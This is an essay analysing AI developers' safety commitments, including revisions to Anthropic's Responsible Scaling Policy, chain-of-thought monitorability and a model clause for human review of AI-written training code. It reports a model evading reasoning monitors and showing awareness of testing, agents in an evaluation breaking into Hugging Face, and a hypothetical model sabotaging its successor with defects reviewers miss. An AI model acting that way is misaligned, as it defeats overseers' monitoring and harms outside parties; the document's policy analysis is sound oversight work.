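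OpenAI had no stated limit to apply, and it released Astra. It cited tests in which Astra respected safety and security restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and noted that the worrying results came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests, but did not consider them substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned, because at the highest reasoning setting Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples.

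The assumption went out of date for OpenAI too, because any developer that uses written reasoning to catch misbehaviour depends on that reasoning being informative, whether or not it has made a promise. By not naming a limit, OpenAI kept the freedom to decide afterwards how much the decline mattered. Davies and Bearman note that the company's disclosure attracted significant scrutiny, and take the release as a sign that pressure on a developer's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

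### Protecting the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Anthropic's older policy made protecting the weights central to its security requirements. Karnofsky now says it isn't obvious that this was the best part of security to prioritise, and he takes some responsibility for that emphasis. He still considers weight security extremely important, but has a better sense of how hard it is to achieve against the strongest attackers.

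The commitment remained relevant because a stolen model would still be dangerous, but it may have put too much emphasis on theft. Karnofsky fears that small, general security improvements got too little attention. For example, a company that spends a year making its model slow to copy might overlook an old staff account through which an intruder could alter training data. He doesn't estimate how much Anthropic neglected, and he counts the faster growth of its capacity for security work as a benefit. Without the commitment, Anthropic might have done less of both kinds of work.

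The requirements for later models involved a different assumption, that a company could defend its weights against state-backed attackers in time. Karnofsky cites a study by RAND, a US research institute, which found that the highest level of security is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka writes that he repeatedly told Anthropic staff their target was unachievable, and that they dismissed him. This is only his account, given afterwards. If it is right, the assumption was doubtful from the start rather than becoming outdated, and Anthropic could have learned this by taking critics seriously before it published the target.

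Earlier commitments have also been too cautious. In 2024, for example, Anthropic decided that an AI's ability to copy itself did not need the strict safeguards the company had first required for it. As this and the cases above show, outdated commitments can restrict developers unnecessarily, but they can also let developers feel safe with a protection that has weakened.

### Describing what reviewers must be able to do

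One reply to the lock-in objection is to define the level by what reviewers must be able to do, without naming a benchmark or technique. In the invented example, they must catch at least 80% of serious planted defects in AI-written training code, whether by reading the model's reasoning, inspecting its actions or using a tool not yet built. If the reasoning became less informative and reviewers did worse as a result, their score would fall, unless better tools made up for the loss, as formal proof has in parts of mathematics. If the score held, the developer would have no reason to stop. The developer also wouldn't be stuck with a benchmark that turned out to be full of errors.

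A commitment not to use a particular technique can fail to prevent the capability that made the technique worrying, and Astra may be an example. Several news reports said that the model used a looped architecture, which lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed mainly because other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until people could not see a model's reasoning steps at all. But OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not account for Astra's greater control over its reasoning, which grew during reinforcement learning. If so, a developer could have promised never to use looped architectures, kept that promise, and still ended up with a model that was just as good at controlling what monitors read.

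Google DeepMind has used a functional definition for one of its safeguards. In February 2025, it proposed automated monitoring as its first protection against a model that deliberately undermines human control, but did not expect monitoring to remain sufficient (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its framework at the time set two levels of ability. A model reaches the first when it could undermine human control if nobody took precautions, and the second when automated monitoring is "no longer adequate".

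The weakness of this definition is the word "adequate". The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its misalignment levels as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and set no explicit criteria for acceptable risk at those levels. The company revised the framework again in April 2026, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, found that the new version still relied on internal judgement with little external accountability.

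OpenAI's position after Astra has the same strength and weakness. The company says that monitorability "need not be via CoT monitoring" and could come from, for example, examining a model's internal activity, which is sensible if written reasoning becomes less useful. OpenAI also says that it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it doesn't say what the limit is. This keeps the limit from going out of date, but it also means outsiders can't tell when a model has crossed it.

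### Fixing the duty and changing the test

Stating a number solves that problem but requires a test, and tests also go out of date. A developer can instead promise to measure and report the same ability every time, using the best method then available. Davies and Bearman take this approach to chain-of-thought monitoring, asking developers to disclose five things: whether outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, how readable the reasoning is, whether it reflects what the model did, how much harmful behaviour the monitors miss, and how much seeing the reasoning helps the monitors. They leave the choice of test to the developer, partly so that developers can't train for a known test.

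Their own proposal shows why some freedom to change the measures is necessary. They circulated a first version in July 2026 and had to update it by November. They had measured readability by the share of the text that counted as human language, and they replaced this with a score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person could follow the text. They also added details of the architecture, because a model might still write out its reasoning while relying on it less. A law that fixed the July measures would have needed amending after four months.

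But developers that choose their own tests produce results that outsiders can't easily compare. Davies and Bearman examined disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and rated all three as complete on only one of the five items, the benefit of access to the reasoning. Even there, the companies used different tasks and measures. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends developing standardised evaluations instead. This would make comparison easier but give developers a fixed target to train for.

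A developer could also choose whichever comparison suits it. At medium reasoning effort, Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol on almost every test. The gap largely closed on several tests when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length. Both comparisons are informative, and OpenAI published both, but a developer that had promised only to "measure monitorability" could have published only the second and kept its promise. The commitment therefore needs rules about who may change the test and how to relate old scores to new ones.

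### Covering kinds of work instead of products

A promise that names a product can fail to cover the same activity elsewhere. OpenAI used to monitor many of its frontier training runs and its employees' use of Codex, its coding tool. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them, but the system wasn't running at the time. OpenAI has since extended internal monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, including in evaluations and training. An earlier promise to monitor all tool use by its most capable models would have covered the evaluation.

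Broad categories lead to disputes about what they cover. If a commitment covers "code that AI systems write for training new models", the developer has to decide whether that includes a script that filters training data, or a spreadsheet formula that chooses which experiment to run next. A narrow reading lets the developer exempt awkward cases, while a very broad one could cover almost everything the company does. Publishing examples of what the category includes can reduce these disputes, though the examples will also go out of date.

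### Putting commitments into law

The lock-in objection has more force against legislation than against company policy, because a company can usually change its own policy faster than a legislature can change a law. An article in Transformer, written during the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that never became law, argues that writing particular if-then commitments into law would be premature because nobody yet knew enough about which capabilities would be dangerous, how to test for them or how to reduce the risks. The history of chain-of-thought monitoring, which relies on a model's written reasoning, supports this argument. If a law passed in December 2025 had required developers to rely on such monitoring, the evidence behind it would have looked much weaker nine months later.

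The article also warns that legislators may act too late if they wait until a model reaches a danger point and then take another 24 months to pass a law. Suppose the danger point is a model that completes eight-hour tasks. If time horizons double every four months, they will double six times in those two years, and models will complete tasks of 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work, by the time the law passes. Rapid progress is therefore a reason both to avoid detailed rules and to start legislating early.

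The article proposes that governments require companies to make and keep if-then commitments, without dictating what the commitments contain. SB 1047 took this approach. The article cites reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI as evidence that companies under competitive pressure will ignore unenforced promises. But a company that writes its own commitment can choose one that is easy to keep, and the law would then require very little of it.

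Karnofsky sees a similar problem with voluntary policies, writing that "with flexibility to do the right thing comes flexibility to do nothing". He hopes outsiders will compare what companies publish and press the weaker ones to improve. If governments wanted strict rules, he would favour a system inspired by US drug regulation, in which developers must show that risks are low but can choose how. He would keep specific lists of safeguards for risks that people understand fairly well, such as those Anthropic's existing ASL-3 protections address.

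For human evaluation, a law could require every frontier developer to have outsiders measure how many serious defects its reviewers catch in AI-written training code, and to stop using the code if the reviewers catch too few. Legislators would not have to predict which tools the reviewers will use. They would still need to authorize a regulator to set the minimum score and approve the tests, because a developer that controlled both could satisfy the law with an easy test.

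## Committing and revising: rules for changing the level

In commit-and-revise, a developer states a failure level now, along with the rules for changing it later. This responds to the objections about uncertainty and lock-in, because the developer doesn't have to claim that the first number is right and can correct it if it's wrong. Much of the commitment's force comes from the rules, because a developer that can change the level at will is no more bound than one with no level. For example, if reviewers score 73% against a floor of 75%, the developer could lower the floor to 70% and carry on without technically breaking its promise.

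Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test case because the company has published nine versions since 2023, with a log of the changes.

### The promise to pause and its exceptions

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that following the policy "implies that we commit to pause" scaling, or delay releasing models, whenever its ability to build stronger models grew faster than its ability to make them safe. It compared writing rules for systems not yet built to "building the airplane while flying it". It therefore described only the next safety level, ASL-3, in detail, and promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any model that needed ASL-3. It also wrote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose such a risk.

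The promise had an exception from the start. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it.

A week after Anthropic published its policy, METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed a wider escape clause. Under METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer could keep scaling if it thought the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

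Anthropic widened its own exception in October 2024. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival created a serious risk for the world by passing a threshold, or being about to pass one, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

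METR's clause is similar to Anthropic's but harder to use. METR wanted developers to invoke the clause only after the lobbying had failed, whereas Anthropic promised to lobby once it had lowered its safeguards. METR also required the developer to admit that its own work was unsafe. Anthropic's stated justification was that it would add little to the risk, which is more comfortable for a company to announce.

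An escape clause of either kind has an advantage over rewriting the policy because it keeps the original standard in place, so everyone can see how far below it the developer is. After a rewrite, the developer can fully comply with a lower standard.

### What changed in 2024 and 2025

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy, with the promise to pause |
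| 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer interval between full assessments; an argued case in place of tests named in advance; wider escape clause |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Promise to pause removed; company plans separated from recommendations to the industry |
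| 3.1 | April 2026 | Threshold for automated research reworded; freedom to pause stated |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons redefined |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Threshold for automated research reworded again; unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 staff instead of all staff with regular clearance |

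With the October 2024 version, Anthropic published a list of four ways it had fallen short of the first policy. It had finished a round of tests three days late. It had replaced a test of autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy called for.

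The new version lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing, and that nobody could yet predict how large a buffer should be. Both reasons are credible, and the company had disclosed its lapses voluntarily. But it relaxed both requirements after missing them, and one extra week would have covered the three-day delay. The changelog contains no figures showing that a longer interval would produce better tests.

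The same version stopped naming tests in advance, because Anthropic's most accurate tests were changing too often for its board to approve each one. It instead required the company to argue that each model was far enough below the thresholds. This gave Anthropic more discretion, but if it couldn't make the argument, it had to treat the model as having crossed a threshold. Because of this default, Anthropic adopted ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed it.

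In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next level in advance. The promise had set a deadline, because without tests for ASL-4 the company could not have gone on to train models that needed ASL-3. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities don't emerge in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It activated ASL-3 in May, so the deadline would have come soon after the company removed it. By then Anthropic had named some thresholds beyond ASL-3, but had not yet worked out the safeguards for them.

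In May itself, Anthropic made another change, excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the main worry in the weapons scenario ASL-3 addressed was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of the few employees able to steal a model. That may be correct, but Anthropic was about to apply the standard for the first time, and its staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such insiders. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had corrected the standard or weakened it to a level the company could meet.

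### What happened to the pause in 2026

Under Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic didn't have it, the company had to pause training any model of equal or greater capability until it did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that rule.

The main reason was a collective action problem. Anthropic argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In the accompanying announcement, it also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that it might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. It decided against defining the higher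 levels loosely enough to comply easily, because it considered this contrary to the spirit of the policy.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic would delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs.

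Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor has weak protections, even though Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. The gap has mattered more since November, when the company declared it had met its threshold for automated research, because that threshold also defines "highly capable". Any pause in such a race would be voluntary, like the company's delay of its next training run until January.

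Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more favourable after studying it. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which in its own view meant falling behind and losing its influence on safety. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to claim that it was adding little to the risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

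The critics' best argument is that many people understood the pause as binding before 2026. Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic failed to correct them. The company gained a reputation for restraint from a promise whose main exception was in a footnote. Eleven other companies have since published similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund worry that some will copy the retreat but not the new reports that came with it. They also list easier promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys a model above a certain capability.

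The collective action problem was also already known in 2023. METR's page discussed it that September, and Anthropic's first policy had an emergency clause. By 2026, Anthropic had learned that governments were not responding as it had hoped. It had expected that by the time its models reached the higher levels, the world would clearly see the danger and help with safeguards that no company could achieve alone. That prediction failed, which is a legitimate reason to revise the policy. It would have been a better reason if Anthropic had stated the prediction in the 2023 policy, along with what would follow if it failed.

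### Telling learning from retreat at the time

In Version 3.0, Anthropic promises to try to avoid making its published safety goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" them. It is right to separate that reason from others, but the company judges its own motives, and a developer that has missed a goal can nearly always find another reason to change it. So outsiders need to look at facts they can check on the day of the change.

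One such fact is whether the developer was failing under the old terms, or about to. By that test, the insider exclusion looks worse than the 2024 decision to relax the trigger for self-copying AI. It also helps to ask whether the stated reason concerns the danger or the burden of compliance. The burden can be a good reason, but it doesn't show that the old level was wrong, and a developer that cites it should say that it is accepting more risk. Version 3.0 comes fairly close to saying so.

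Outsiders can also ask the developer what later evidence would show that the change was a mistake. A developer that believes its reason for the change should find it easy to make a prediction that can be checked. For example, when Anthropic lengthened the interval between assessments, it could have predicted that its tests would detect more of what its models could do, and reported a year later whether they had.

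The changes of July 2026 show how much timing alone can mislead. Anthropic reworded its research threshold to address a case raised in discussion. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its former rate without AI's help, but that help restores the former rate. AI has then doubled the speed of progress, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. The comparison has also changed. Version 3.0 measured against progress from 2018 to 2024, while version 3.4 also requires double the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without much help from AI.

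Both changes make the threshold harder to reach, or at least no easier. The rewording took effect on 8 July, and METR later thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. An observer who knew only those dates would suspect that Anthropic had changed the wording to avoid meeting the threshold. But in November the company declared that it had met the threshold under the stricter wording. The July change now looks more like an honest attempt at a definition, though nobody could have known that in July. If Anthropic had reported in the summer where it stood under both wordings, observers could have judged the change without waiting until November.

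### What each revision rule prevents

| Rule | What it prevents | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change the level only before the next result is known | Lowering the level to fit a bad score | The developer may see the bad score coming |
| Give public notice | Sudden changes that nobody can challenge | A patient developer can wait |
| Get outside approval | Changes that only the developer thinks justified | The approver may be weak, or too cautious |
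| Tighten quickly, loosen slowly | A gradual slide towards lower standards | Some changes do both |
| Set an expiry date, with a stricter default afterwards | Keeping an outdated level through neglect | The developer may renew without thinking |
| Publish results under old and new levels | Hiding what a change achieved | Some old tests stop working |

A ban on changes after the result is weaker than it seems, because developers can often guess how a test will go. Suppose a developer expects its reviewers to score about 74%, give or take four points (one standard deviation). With a floor of 75%, the reviewers have a 60% chance of failing. Lowering the floor to 70% the week before the test cuts that chance to 16% without breaking the rule. The ban should therefore start when reviewers first handle the new model's work, since they will then begin to notice how hard it is to evaluate.

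A notice period has a similar limit. If reviewers now catch 86% of defects and lose three points every four months, a developer can foresee that they will fall below 75% in about 16 months, so having to give 90 days' notice won't hinder it much. Notice is more useful against hurried changes, and it gives employees and outsiders time to object. Anthropic has loosened its notice rule. In version 2.2 of its policy, it promised to publish changes before they took effect, but versions 3.0 and 3.4 allow it to publish them on the day they take effect. In 2023, METR asked for policy changes to be neither rushed nor opaque. Anthropic's changelog makes the changes reasonably clear, but nothing in the policy prevents a rushed one.

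#### Who approves a change

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the policy describes as an external body. The Trust cannot veto them. In April 2026, the company began requiring the Trust's approval for the choice of outside reviewers. It could also require the Trust's approval for any change that loosens a threshold.

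A veto would have drawbacks. The Trust would depend largely on Anthropic's account of the evidence. It might also refuse too often, because it would be blamed for allowing a change that ended badly but hardly at all for blocking a good one. Requiring it to answer by a deadline and publish its reasons would reduce that tendency. For a commitment about human evaluation, the Trust would also need someone who understands the tests. Otherwise it could miss a change that keeps the floor the same but makes the planted errors easier to find.

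#### Changes that loosen and tighten at once

Tightening quickly and loosening slowly makes sense when missing a failure does much more harm than a false alarm. But someone has to decide whether each change tightens or loosens the threshold. Anthropic's May 2026 revision of its threshold for novel weapons is hard to classify because a model could cross either version without crossing the other. Under version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help an expert-backed team to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The later wording demands more of the AI, which has to replace a scarce specialist whom the team would otherwise need to recruit. But it also covers less destructive weapons, since their consequences need only be comparable to those of COVID-19.

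The simplest solution is to treat a mixed change as a loosening. A developer that wants the stricter part immediately can adopt it separately.

The rule can also discourage developers from tightening the level. A developer that raises its floor from 80% to 85% and then finds that good reviewers can't reach it faces months of procedure to go back. A trial period would help. The stricter level would apply at once and lapse after six months unless the developer confirmed it.

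#### Expiry dates and double reporting

Many contracts and some laws lapse unless renewed. If a safety commitment lapsed this way, a developer would be rewarded for doing nothing, so the default after the date has to be stricter than the terms that lapse. Anthropic's 2023 promise about ASL-4 had this structure, since failing to write the tests would have stopped the company from training stronger models. Its fate shows that removing an expiry date should count as loosening the commitment, because otherwise a developer that is going to miss the date can delete it.

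Double reporting takes the least work of these rules and would probably have done the most to settle the arguments about Anthropic. If a developer changes only the floor, it can publish one test score beside both the old and new floors. If it changes the test, someone has to keep running the old one for a while. Sometimes the old test no longer gives useful results, as was increasingly true of Anthropic's threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. The developer should then say that it can no longer tell whether it would have passed, which is also useful information.

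### Commitments without a fixed level

Some developers may prefer to commit to a range instead of a single number, so that they have less need to revise it. For example, reviewers who catch more than 80% of defects could carry on, and those who catch less than 70% would have to stop. Anything in between would require an outside check and published reasons. New evidence that 74% is worse than it looked could then affect the decision without a change to the text. But the bottom of the range is still a fixed level, and the developer will want to lower it when reviewers score 69%, so it needs the same rules for revision as a single number.

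A duty to show periodically that human evaluation works is more flexible, and resembles the argued case that Anthropic adopted in 2024. Outdated tests are less of a problem because the developer can use the best evidence available at the time. But without a pass mark, the developer can accept weaker evidence each year without changing its policy, so critics have no revision to challenge. Anthropic partly addressed this in Version 2.2's rules for deployed models by committing to specify in advance what evidence would show that its safeguards were keeping risk within the accepted range.

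The third alternative is to publish reports without promising anything about levels. Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, come close to this. In them, Anthropic has to explain whether it believes it has crossed its thresholds, whether the benefits justify the risks, and which protections have changed since the last report. It may depart from protections it has described, as long as it tracks and reports the noteworthy changes and tries hard to avoid a lasting, significant rise in risk.

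Such reports may be more candid than a test that can trigger a halt, for the reasons Karnofsky gives about pressure on assessors, but they come after the event. A team that accepts 50 AI-written changes a day will accept more than 6,000 in the six months between two reports. If readers then learn that reviewers were catching only 60% of serious defects, they can complain, but the code will already be in use and may have helped to train the next model.

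Reports are sensible where nobody can yet measure how well people judge the work, as in open-ended research. For training code, an assessor can plant defects and count how many of them reviewers catch, so a floor with rules for revising it gives outsiders more to hold the developer to than reports do.

### A model clause for AI-written training code

A commitment for the invented example could read as follows:

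1. This clause covers all code that AI systems write for training new models, including scripts that prepare data or run experiments.
2. Twice a year, an outside assessor plants 600 serious defects in code awaiting review. Reviewers must catch at least 75% of them and wrongly reject no more than 10% of sound changes.
3. If reviewers fail, or no valid test takes place on time, the developer stops accepting this code until they pass. The board may suspend the halt once, for up to 30 days, if it announces publicly that human review of the code has failed.
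4. The developer may tighten these terms at once. Any change that loosens them, even in part, needs 90 days' public notice and the approval of an outside panel that the developer cannot dismiss. Deleting the clause counts as loosening it.
5. A looser term does not apply to a test that has begun or to a model that reviewers already work with, and does not lift a halt.
6. For a year after any change, the assessor publishes results under both the old and the new terms.
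7. If the developer and the panel do not renew these terms each year, the floor rises to 85%.

There are enough defects that chance won't decide most results, but a score within three or four points of the floor will still be uncertain. Item 3 is adapted from METR's escape clause and lets the board continue for a short time only if it admits what has gone wrong.

#### A justified revision

Suppose reviewers catch 480 of the 600 planted defects, or 80%. They catch 285 of the 300 simple defects and 195 of the 300 subtle ones. The developer then introduces a program that catches every simple defect before a person sees the code. Reviewers now see only the subtle defects and still catch 195 of the 300, or 65%, which is below the floor. Yet the program and the reviewers together catch 495 of the 600, or 82.5%, so review as a whole has improved slightly.

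The developer proposes that the program and the reviewers together must catch at least 80% of defects, and that reviewers must catch at least 60% of those the program misses. Part of the proposal is stricter and part is looser, so the whole change needs notice and approval. Until the new terms apply, the assessor shows the test changes to reviewers before the program checks them. The reviewers score 80% as before, and work continues.

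The panel can see that people catch 65% of subtle defects with or without the program, so their score would have fallen only because they no longer see the easy cases. That is a good reason to approve the change. The panel might still ask for a second floor above 60%, because a model sabotaging its successor would introduce exactly the defects that the program misses.

#### A self-serving revision

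In another year, a new model arrives and reviewers catch 426 of the 600 defects, or 71%, so item 3 requires a halt. Staff then notice that 90 of the defects were in scripts that run experiments, and that reviewers caught 30 of those. Without the scripts, the score would be 396 out of 510, or 78%. The developer announces that such scripts were never really training code and proposes to remove them from the clause.

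If the developer could revise at will, it would publish the 78% and resume work the same day. Under the clause, narrowing the coverage counts as loosening, so the halt continues while the panel considers the proposal. The panel can ask what the developer has learned about these scripts since it wrote them into item 1. If the only new fact is that reviewers are bad at checking them, the panel has a reason to keep them in. If it approves the change anyway, the assessor will publish both scores for the next year, so anyone can see whether the developer passes only because of the exclusion.

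A more patient developer would have proposed the same change six months earlier, before the new model arrived, with a plausible memo about the difference between scripts and training code. The notice period would not have stopped the change, and a panel with no evidence of trouble might well have agreed to it. Double reporting would then have been the main protection, because the first test with the new model would have shown 71% under the old terms. A voluntary clause also cannot stop a board that decides to ignore it. Breaking a published rule is more conspicuous than amending one, but only a contract or a law could give anyone outside the company the power to enforce the halt.
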